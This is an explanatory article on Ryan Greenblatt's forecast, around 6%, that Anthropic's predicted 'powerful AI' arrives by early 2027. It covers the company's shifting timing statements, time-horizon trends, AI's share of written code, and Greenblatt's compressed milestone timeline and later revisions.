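# Ryan Greenblatt on Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

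## What Anthropic predicted, and how firmly

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, told the public and the United States government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in very many copies. In November 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt turned this statement into a forecast that others could check, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. He explained his reasons in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a loose name for the same thing. The forecast is still open in December 2026, because Greenblatt chose the start of July 2027 as the date by which one could call it clearly false.

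Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, which does technical work on reducing the risks from rogue AIs. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, now lists him among its technical staff. His forum profile still gave the Redwood title in September 2026, so he may hold both positions. He thinks systems at least as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI are plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and that society is badly underprepared for them. He gives Anthropic some credit for having made a prediction. When Greenblatt (2025) announced the post on 3 November, he said he hoped an explicit timeline would let people update "before it is too late".

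Much of the argument depends on two terms. The first is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a six-hour time horizon may take only minutes on a task that takes a human six hours, and it may fail. METR produces the best-known measurements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised them in his newsletter, *Import AI 455* (2026), as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and roughly 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025.

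The other term is full automation of AI research, which means that AI advances AI with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human labor would. Greenblatt treats this as the minimum that powerful AI must be able to do. A company with a vast number of AIs that could program and do mathematics at a Nobel level would probably not need people to run its experiments.

### The definition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. He had in mind a model with these properties:

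- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch.
- It has every interface available to a person who works remotely, including video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own and asks for clarification where a smart employee would.
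- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei's summary of all this was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Anthropic used a shorter list in a submission dated 6 March to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had requested advice for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) named four properties: intellect, interfaces, autonomy over long tasks, and control of physical equipment. The bar is a little lower here. The AI's intellect has to be "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners rather than simply greater, and Anthropic dropped the requirements for better-than-the-best skill at every interface, for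 speed, and for millions of copies. But it kept the phrase about a country of geniuses, which means little without a large number of copies, and referred readers to Amodei's essay for a fuller account.

Greenblatt rejected the idea that Anthropic was predicting something weaker than the essay describes. On that reading, "powerful AI" covers a broad range of capability, and the forecast refers to the bottom of the range while the essay describes the middle or top. He argued that the submission and the essay are too alike for this, and that it would be rather misleading to publish that description next to a date meant for something else. His reasoning seems right. He did find one real ambiguity, in the phrase about tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It could mean the time a human would need, which is a time horizon, or the time the AI runs unattended, in which case the tasks could be far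 larger, since an AI works faster than a person at whatever it is good at.

### The wordings of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic and Amodei described the timing in several inconsistent ways within six months. The probabilities below are Greenblatt's rough interpretations of their wording.

| Where | Words on timing | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | A substantial chance, perhaps above 25% |
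| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | The same |
| The submission's introduction | "will be built during this Administration" | Perhaps 80% before January 2029 |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Above 50% |

Anthropic predicted early 2027 most firmly in the blog post, which also has the weakest sourcing. It attributed the prediction to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he didn't make it there. He set aside the question of timing, assumed powerful AI would come reasonably soon, and discussed the five to ten years after that. Greenblatt called the mismatch strange. The submission also gives a longer window than the blog post. "Late 2026 or 2027" runs to the end of December 2027, so powerful AI arriving that November would fit the submission's prediction but not the blog post's.

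Clark gave the same dates in a Politico interview that month, which makes it less likely that someone in the communications department simply dropped a "could". Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted him as speaking of "this notion" that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. Willison added that he tends to ignore such talk from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he takes Clark more seriously because of his long-running newsletter.

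The sentence about "this Administration" is the most confident, though it concerns a later date. If the chance of powerful AI arriving in a given month, assuming it had not arrived already, were constant, an 80% chance by January 2029 would mean about a 60% chance by July 2027. The monthly chance presumably rises as systems improve, which would lower the July 2027 figure. Greenblatt thought the sentence probably implied a fairly high chance by mid-2027 but was compatible with one as low as 25%. At 25%, however, 55 of the 80 percentage points would have to fall in the last year and a half of the presidential term.

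Anthropic had given no number, so Greenblatt settled on 50% and said openly that this was an assumption. That figure is between the readings, and it is about the lowest probability that "we expect" can mean in ordinary English.

The choice affects how much anyone should learn from the outcome. If the deadline passes without powerful AI, a reader who began undecided between Greenblatt's 6% and a forecast of 50% should shift the odds toward Greenblatt by 94 to 50, or a bit less than two to one. If Anthropic meant only 25%, the shift would be 94 to 75, which is very small. Success would be much stronger evidence, favoring the 50% forecast by about eight to one. Greenblatt, who didn't do this calculation, also thought that one failed forecast at 50% should not change opinions very much, but he insisted that the people who made it should admit the failure and revise their views.

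### Did the company believe it?

Greenblatt attributed the prediction to Anthropic, Amodei and Clark, and as far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date. He knew of nobody else at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of Amodei and Clark's colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the March forecast was still the company's view.

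Some commenters on the post doubted even this. One thought Anthropic was only loosely committed to the prediction. In this commenter's view, Amodei's original "could" was defensible, but the claim later became one about the most likely date. It then stopped appearing for a while, and the only recent reference the commenter knew of was Clark's September remark. The commenter also said Anthropic had given so little argument for such a surprising claim that outsiders with the same data could not reconstruct its reasoning. The commenter guessed that the prediction was a "slightly stale" company line that nobody had officially rescinded, and that Anthropic would either update it or quietly drop it.

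Another commenter argued that if Anthropic expected to own a country of geniuses by 2028, it would surely expect more revenue that year than the $70 billion or so it had reportedly projected. One reply was that the arrival of such a system doesn't fit into an earnings forecast, because it would quickly lead to superintelligence and the end of business as usual. Another was that AI companies have reasons to aim low, because repeatedly beating an ambitious target is better than publishing one that sounds insane and missing it, and because forecasting explosive growth in a legally serious document might alarm third parties.

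The revenue projection is evidence that Anthropic wasn't nearly certain of powerful AI, but it does little to show whether the company's real probability was 50% or 25%. Greenblatt expected AI company revenue to be running at around $100 billion a year by May 2027, even though he thought powerful AI very unlikely. A projection of $70 billion for one company in 2028 therefore looks like a plan for a world without powerful AI. But a company that put the chance of powerful AI at 50% could still make that plan, since a revenue projection is only much use to investors if powerful AI doesn't arrive.

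### What its leaders said in 2026

The prediction that Anthropic would update or quietly drop the date has held up fairly well. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay about the dangers of AI. He repeated his full 2024 definition of powerful AI, so he did not lower the standard. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out, and that there was a strong chance it would come very soon. He presented this as a restatement of his earlier essay, but his earliest date had moved from "as early as 2026" to January 2027, a shift of about a year in the fifteen months between the essays.

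Amodei sounded surer elsewhere in the essay. He wrote that if the exponential trend continued, which he said was not certain, it could not "possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than humans at essentially everything, according to the extract in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation, in a line quoted in Lockwood's online notes on the essay. In its own account, Axios said Amodei strongly believed that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, dropping the "could" much as Anthropic's blog post had.

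In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei's sentence used "could" and not "probably will be", and judged that this was "not a full doubling down". He worried that Amodei had been less careful in other settings, including in the previous two weeks, and that people would remember Amodei for a stupid prediction if powerful AI had not arrived by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving by then at less than 10%, which is close to Greenblatt's figure even though it allows an extra half year.

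In May 2026 Clark gave probabilities for a forecast, which Anthropic had not done in 2025. He forecast AI research with no human involvement, in which a frontier model can autonomously train its own successor. He put the chance of this at about 60% by the end of 2028 and, if pushed, 30% for 2027, and he did not expect it in 2026. He thought AI could already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He was less confident about 2027 because research also seems to need creativity and unorthodox ideas, which AI systems had not yet shown in a transformative way. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he said, he will conclude that the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that human invention must repair.

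These numbers are hard to reconcile with the forecast of March 2025. If powerful AI must at least be able to automate AI research, as Greenblatt assumes, then Clark cannot consistently give powerful AI more than about a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and his figure for the middle of that year should be lower. A 30% chance is still several times Greenblatt's 6%, but it is much less certain than "will be built".

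Clark wrote this in his own newsletter, mostly from public information, but he said much the same as head of the Anthropic Institute. Speaking from the company's headquarters for a May column on the intelligence explosion, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 it was "more likely than not" that someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so on its own. In a lecture at Oxford later that month, he predicted that humans and AI working together would make a Nobel-level discovery within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). That period includes early 2027, but a joint discovery is a much smaller claim than his and Anthropic's earlier forecast that AI systems would by then have the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

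Amodei remained the more bullish of the two. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on government policy, that powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power) continue "for only a year or two longer". "Likely" is stronger than the "could" of his two earlier essays, though it now depends on a condition. A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028, and Greenblatt's deadline falls roughly at the start of that range.

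Both men had softened the date by the summer of 2026, and neither presented the new timing as a correction. In late November 2026, Anthropic's blog post still included the sentence about late 2026 or early 2027.

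## How Greenblatt made the prediction testable

Anthropic's definition mostly describes how clever and independent powerful AI would be, and people could argue for years about whether a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt instead asked what work such a system could take over. Given its ability, its speed and the number of copies, he inferred three things:

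- It could fully, or virtually fully, automate AI research, given a fixed supply of data and computing power. People might occasionally settle a trade-off between priorities, but the work would not wait for them.
- It could do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields, once it had enough context. It would not have to do this everywhere at once, because there might not be enough computing power.
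- It could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Again this need not happen all at once, but Greenblatt guessed that there would be enough copies for more than a quarter of such work in America, if companies used them for it and regulation allowed it.

Greenblatt set aside one alternative to this reading because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses". In that alternative, each AI would match a Nobel Prize winner, but all of them together would lack the variety of minds in a large company. If research depends on that variety, the AI could do any single job without being able to replace a whole laboratory.

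Greenblatt counts the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the three. He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year and added two more to be charitable. He gave no rule for scoring cases in between, such as AI that could automate AI research by then but not most office work.

Employees of AI companies should find the test of AI research fairly easy to judge, since their employers will automate their own research as soon and as much as they can. The other two tests are harder to judge because an AI that could do a job may not be doing it yet. It takes time to give the AI the relevant knowledge, and employers adopt new tools slowly. Secrecy also makes the prediction harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would exist, so the prediction could come true inside a company months before the public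 knew. Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to follow soon after, because the company would either release the system (or something close to it) or disclose credible evidence of what it could do.

### Amodei's prediction about code

Greenblatt wanted a way to check the prediction before July 2027, so that people would find out sooner if it was wrong and have time to change their plans if it was right. The ideal early check would be something that Anthropic expected and he did not, and that would change his mind if it happened.

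Greenblatt found only one public candidate. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and "may be" writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still decide what the software should do and its overall design.

Seven months later Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the prediction false, even on the charitable reading that it concerned only Anthropic. Greenblatt estimated from this exchange and private conversations with employees that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged,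 meaning the code its staff added to shared codebases. A minority of teams were at around 90%. Counting every useful script, including those used once and thrown away, would bring the whole company closer to 90%, but he doubted that most listeners had understood Amodei that way.

The prediction did much worse when applied to all software. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates are so far below the predicted 90% that their exact values hardly matter.

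Greenblatt took Amodei to mean that the 90% prediction had about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. Greenblatt himself now expected it to take nine to fifteen months from the original prediction, which would be June 2026 at the latest. The prediction came true at Anthropic roughly a year late, and the company's later figures suggest that it took about as long as Greenblatt expected or slightly longer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This count is conservative because the company's records miss some of Claude's work, and some of the remaining lines weren't typed by a human either. The share was over 90% in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market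 listing.

The twelve-month prediction was hedged, and by March 2026 it was true of some individuals. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. The prediction probably wasn't true of Anthropic as a whole, given the May figure, and it still isn't true of the industry. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reported that AI agents opened just over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. People also use AI to write changes they propose themselves, so its share of the code may well be higher.

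Greenblatt thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of productivity. He guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, rather than ten times, if AI wrote 90% of their code. AI makes code so easy to write that people produce a lot that is barely worth having, which raises AI's share much more than it raises useful output. Anthropic's staff had reported speedups of only 20% to 40% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a time when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

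One commenter doubted this, arguing that merged code has to meet a standard, so a 90% share should make engineers at least four times as productive unless quality had collapsed. But review mainly keeps out bad code, and much of the extra code may be good but unimportant. In Anthropic's own numbers, too, volume is only loosely tied to usefulness. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic called almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. For the third quarter, 金融界 gave a figure of more than 45 times. Even if the two counts differ somewhat in method, nobody should believe that engineers became five times as useful in three months. In September, when Claude wrote over 90% of the code, the company credited it with "leading" only 26% of AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads'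 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Greenblatt was bothered more by Amodei's failure to clearly admit missing the date than by the miss itself. He worried that if Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI also proved wrong, the company would admit it late or not at all.

### The compressed timeline

Greenblatt knew of no other predictions from Anthropic about what 2026 should look like, so he wrote some on its behalf. He assumed that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027 and that progress would be fairly smooth, with no sudden breakthrough. AI would then have to be visibly approaching that level in the months before.

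He took the sequence of events from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and soon surpasses people at everything. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published it, though their median dates were somewhat later. Greenblatt believed that Anthropic expected a similar sequence. In any case, he thought powerful AI could hardly arrive by early 2027 unless AI first sped up AI research a great deal. He then shortened the scenario in four steps:

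1. He located powerful AI within it, halfway between a "superhuman AI researcher" and the more capable "superhuman remote worker". AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* puts the superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, and Greenblatt put the halfway point in September.
2. He located the present. Real AI in October 2025 seemed to him about four months behind, at the level the scenario describes for June 2025. From June 2025 to September 2027 is 27 months.
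3. He compared this with the time available. From October 2025 to March 2027 is only 17 months, which is ten fewer: four because the real world had fallen behind, and six because powerful AI has to arrive sooner. Everything must therefore happen in 17/27 of the time, or about 0.6.
4. He applied the fraction to the scenario's six-month gap between full automation of coding and powerful AI, which shrinks to about three and a half months. This puts the full automation of research engineering, the software work of building and running experiments and training, at around December 2026.

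He filled in the earlier months by judgment, on the assumption that progress would keep accelerating.

The four-month lag is the least certain of these numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's forecasts for 2025 and estimated that real progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That would be a lag of about two months by October, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. The fraction would then be 17/25, or about 0.7, and the gap about four months instead of three and a half. An error of this size barely changes the milestones.

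The table shows the result, with Greenblatt's own forecast in the last two rows. An engineering speedup of 2x means AI is as valuable to the company as having all its research engineers work twice as fast, including in meetings and design. It does not mean AI progress doubles.

| Date | Engineering speedup | Length of task at which AI usually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours |
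| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated | |
| February 2027 | AI research fully automated | |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |
| *Greenblatt's forecast, end of 2026* | 1.75x | Nearly a day |
| *Greenblatt's forecast, early 2027* | About 2x | A full work day |

The task lengths refer to engineering tasks picked at random within an AI company. The comparison is with a normal engineer who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. Random selection matters because AI does much better on some kinds of work than on others. Greenblatt's timeline has AI rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in October or November 2026, a huge project whose results are easy to check. But he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive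 easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he already thought by March 2026 that AI could often do easily checked tasks that would take people months. Reaching the compiler milestone early would therefore be weak evidence of how well AI can do the messier work in the table.

Other milestones were closer to daily work at an AI company. By March 2026, AI would usually succeed at substantial improvements to training efficiency that would take an expert a few days, and engineers would write very little code by hand. By June, it would be able to write production-ready software to run a large Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, on Amazon's Trainium chips. By September, it would be able to do the job of a junior research engineer with a bit of management, though it would still fail at many tasks that the best engineers finish in a week.

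Anthropic never endorsed Greenblatt's milestones, which limits what missing one can prove. Greenblatt acknowledged that the company might expect AI to speed up research less than he had assumed, and might also expect a smaller step from automated engineering to powerful AI. In that case, progress could fall somewhat behind the table and powerful AI could still arrive on time, but a large delay would require a sudden jump later. The table is also only a middle case. Greenblatt reasoned that if Anthropic gave powerful AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027, some of that probability had to fall earlier, presumably more than 25% before October 2026.

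Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 is close to the table's entry for March. The compressed timeline allows five months for progress that he expected to take fourteen, and he described his expected pace as three to four times slower. He was not certain, and gave a 15% chance that AI would speed up engineering more than tenfold by the end of 2026.

### Measuring progress from outside

AI companies rarely publish how long a task their models can handle in ordinary internal work, so Greenblatt estimated it from public data. He halved METR's 50% time horizon because METR times contractors on its own set of tasks, whereas the timeline concerns a company's own engineers and real tasks. A METR horizon of 3 hours in October 2025 becomes 1.5 hours in the table. An eight-hour task inside a company corresponds to a METR horizon of 16 hours, and a two-week task (80 working hours) corresponds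 to 160 hours.

The factor is a guess that fitted about six months of models, and Greenblatt said it was unclear how it would change. He also expected that METR might run out of sufficiently hard tasks by the end of 2026, so people would have to rely on other benchmarks and on descriptions of what AI could do. The engineering speedup is even harder to check because nobody can observe how the same engineers would have done without AI.

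### What he would conclude

Greenblatt wrote down in advance how different outcomes in 2026 would change his mind. If AI had matched the compressed timeline in June, with a speedup of about 3x and success at multi-week tasks, he would have expected a speedup of more than 10x by the end of the year. He would have given full automation of AI research a 20% chance before May 2027 and a 50% chance by around mid-2029. For powerful AI, his figures would have been 15% by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031.

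So even if the June milestones had all been met, Greenblatt would only have raised his 6% to 15%. This seems a small change for a check that was supposed to bring him substantially toward Anthropic's view, though it would have moved his forecasts for later dates a good deal. Missing the milestones would not have reduced the 6% to zero either. He thought that meeting them would probably lead to a tenfold speedup by December, and he gave that speedup only a 15% chance, so he can't have thought they were more than about 30% likely to be met. Cases in which they were met therefore account for at most about 4.5 percentage points of his 6% (15% of 30%). At least a quarter of the 6% must come from cases in which they were missed and something changed abruptly afterward.

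If 2026 went as Greenblatt expected, he would move his own dates slightly later and lower his probability of full automation of AI research before 2029 by a fair amount. He would also become more confident that current methods would lead to powerful AI within fifteen years, and probably within ten. He thought Anthropic should treat the same outcome as a dramatic failure of its view, admit the mistake and give more weight to measured trends such as METR's. If progress were visibly slower than he expected, he would move his dates later still, and he thought Anthropic should change its view even more.

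He also considered the possibility that progress would be faster than he forecast but slower than the compressed timeline. He would then shift his prediction for powerful AI earlier, and Anthropic should probably shift its prediction later.

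## Why Greenblatt gave it about 6%, and what he later revised

Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely mainly because it would require much faster progress than any trend he looked at. In Redwood Research's post, he relied most on METR's time horizons, which had grown exponentially for years. If that trend continued, AI would succeed at about half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks by the end of 2026. He expected AI to do substantially worse on an AI company's own tasks, which are harder to check than METR's. An AI that fails at half of its 16-hour tasks can't replace a company's research engineers, which the compressed timeline requires by December 2026.

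Others made much the same extrapolation. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, got a little under 20 hours from the long-run trend in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra had guessed 24 hours in January in case progress was speeding up, but by March already thought this much too conservative.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The table extends METR's October 2025 figure of about 3 hours by fourteen months. The last column halves the result for work inside an AI company, as Greenblatt did.

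| Doubling time | METR time horizon, December 2026 | Equivalent inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 5.5 months | 17.5 hours | 9 hours |
| 3.5 months | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| 1 month | About 49,000 hours | About 12 working years |

Greenblatt expected the length of task AI can do to double roughly every 5.5 months, and thought a somewhat shorter doubling time pretty likely. Even if it doubled every 3.5 months, AI would be doing only about three days' work at a time in December. The compressed timeline requires it to double in less than a month. Between March and June 2026, the length of task has to rise from a day to two weeks, which is more than three doublings in three months.

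A few months earlier, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. At 170 days, which is close to his later 5.5 months, AI would need another four years to reach 80% success on month-long tasks. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially around that point. He wasn't very confident about extending the trend so far, because growth in computing power would probably slow toward the end of the period and the time horizon might begin to grow faster than exponentially.

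His other evidence was less precise. He expected AI to need another year or more to reach the ceiling on SWE-bench, RE-bench and Terminal-Bench, three sets of test tasks that are much easier than a research engineer's whole job. He thought automating that job would then take more than a year, and perhaps a few. In arriving at 6%, he also gave some weight to the views of people who predict very short timelines, including Amodei, so the trends alone would presumably have led him to a lower figure.

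### How the trend could break

Greenblatt thought powerful AI this soon would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough. It seemed to him that breakthroughs big enough to push automated programming above its trend come about every ten years. Smaller advances are already part of the trend. At that rate, there is about a 12% chance of a breakthrough in the sixteen months between his post and March 2027, and it would have to come early enough for someone to build powerful AI with it.

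One commenter thought the next breakthrough might come in four to six years rather than eight to twelve, because many more people now work on machine learning and AI helps them run experiments. If breakthroughs came every five years on average, the chance of one in the same sixteen months would be about 23%, so the 6% is quite sensitive to this guess. Greenblatt leaned the other way, because progress in a growing field averages over more separate contributions and should become smoother, unless a few rare discoveries matter far more than the rest.

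Some people expected a jump without any new idea, once AI companies learned to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Greenblatt took a version of this seriously at the start of 2025, when it seemed possible that AI would reach 8-hour tasks by August. Companies scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. But Greenblatt noted that August that progress was only somewhat faster than before, and there were no very large jumps. This is decent evidence against a jump from the next round of scaling, though companies may simply have been doing it badly.

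Another argument was that the time horizon would start doubling faster and faster. We have good reason to expect this eventually, because an AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep going on a task of any length, so at some point each doubling should be easier than the one before. Greenblatt disagreed about the timing. To automate research engineering by the end of 2026, almost the full effect would have to arrive within the next two doublings, somewhere between 2-hour and 8-hour tasks. Some choices of parameters could roughly fit this to the historical data, but a plain exponential was simpler and fitted better.

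He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trends altogether. A year and a half earlier, AI could barely program as an agent, working through a task by itself. He considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first model that could do this even a bit. By November 2025 AI was decent at many kinds of agentic programming, and he could easily imagine another year and a half being enough to automate engineering. AI also looked likely to max out every concrete benchmark within a year or two, so a forecast of slower progress had to rely on an abstract measure like the time horizon. And companies had not yet tried hard to train models for long tasks.

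Greenblatt accepted part of this. The trend is only about three and a half years old if it starts with GPT-3.5, the earlier models in it could barely do agentic work, and people may have picked it out because it happened to look tidy. These doubts made him put more weight on very fast progress, which is why he gave a 15% chance to a more than tenfold engineering speedup by the end of 2026. But he thought that even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not.

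### From automated engineering to powerful AI

The compressed timeline allows three and a half months between automated engineering and powerful AI. Greenblatt thought the gap was reasonably likely to be more than a year, and suggested a range of one to four years.

He also thought that automated engineering itself was further off than METR's trend might suggest. Greenblatt treated the date when the trend reaches reliable multi-month tasks as only a rough lower bound, because real tasks are messier than METR's. Companies might partly make up for this by training AI on their own code and on AI research in particular. METR also compares AI with good software engineers, whereas full automation requires AI to beat the best research engineers at their hardest tasks, and AI often takes more than a year to get from the level of decent professionals to that of the very best. The whole job may also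 require many skills that most tasks don't, and these may be the hardest to train. AI could therefore do almost everything in engineering, impressively, for some time before a company could do without engineers.

Partial automation should help close these gaps, but Greenblatt estimated that making engineers effectively ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. This is also why he doubted that AI would speed up its own development enough to exceed the trend before 2027. He expected a massive speedup eventually, which shortened his timelines considerably, but he thought it would take more capable AI.

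Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) has a similar estimate for April 2026, when Greenblatt thought AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the labor in AI research, and improving algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms, in turn, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data.

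Rough arithmetic shows how a tenfold gain in engineering can make overall progress only 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms make up 70% of progress and everything else continues as before, algorithms must improve twice as fast to reach that total (0.3 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7). In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so doubling that rate takes four times as much effective labor. A tenfold gain in engineering alone could plausibly produce only a fourfold gain in all research labor, because people still have to choose and interpret the experiments.

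In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the same square-root model and concluded that AI must make research labor about ten times faster to double the overall pace of progress. In the model, the required speedup is four to nine times at first, then rises as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Cotra called the tenfold figure very uncertain. It is roughly in line with Greenblatt's estimate, but it isn't an independent check because Greenblatt helped with the modeling.

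In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt had associated that effect with a tenfold engineering speedup. If the calculation and his conversion are both right, the speedup to which he had given a 15% chance arrived before the end of 2026.

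Even then, powerful AI would arrive soon only if automated engineering quickly led to automated research, either because little else was missing or because progress had become so fast. Automated research would then have to lead quickly to AI that can do nearly anything. Greenblatt had some sympathy for this story, but he thought it might well not work out.

### Two checks by readers

One commenter on the post thought Greenblatt was relying on the old seven-month doubling time for the time horizon and argued for 3.45 months instead. Doubling times had been shorter in recent years. Models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which surprised many people but would be on trend at the faster rate. The commenter also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expected AI to move from tasks of several hours to tasks of several days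 in 2026.

Greenblatt replied that he expected a doubling time of 5.5 months, not seven, and that the compressed timeline needed one of less than a month. The commenter turned out to be right about the recent pace, since Greenblatt later put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. This counts against his forecast of what AI could do at the end of 2026, but much less against the 6%, because a 3.5-month doubling time still leaves AI far short of automated engineering.

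Another commenter checked the 6% without any theory of AI progress, using Laplace's rule of succession. The rule uses only the length of a run to estimate the chance that it will continue. After *n* successes in a row, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). METR's exponential had held for six years, so the chance of it holding for a seventh is 7/8. The chance of a break within two years is about 22%, and if half of all breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break is 11%. The commenter treated this as an upper limit because powerful AI would require an especially large break, and so found 6% plausible.

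This is a weak check because two years from the post is November 2027, well past the deadline, and the rule doesn't indicate how large a break would be. Also, the doubling time had already fallen from about 210 days to 135 by August 2025. Someone who counts that as an upward break would probably give another one more than an 11% chance.

### What he revised in April 2026

By the spring of 2026 Greenblatt thought he had been too conservative. In a post that Redwood Research published in April, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, or perhaps 26% if he had to be exact. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had been significantly better than he expected, and then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He had previously expected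 progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now he expected it to be a good deal faster.

Greenblatt was most clearly wrong about software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. On these tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep changing the program until it passes them, so a mistake wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Companies can also train models on such tasks more easily. Greenblatt tried two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality.

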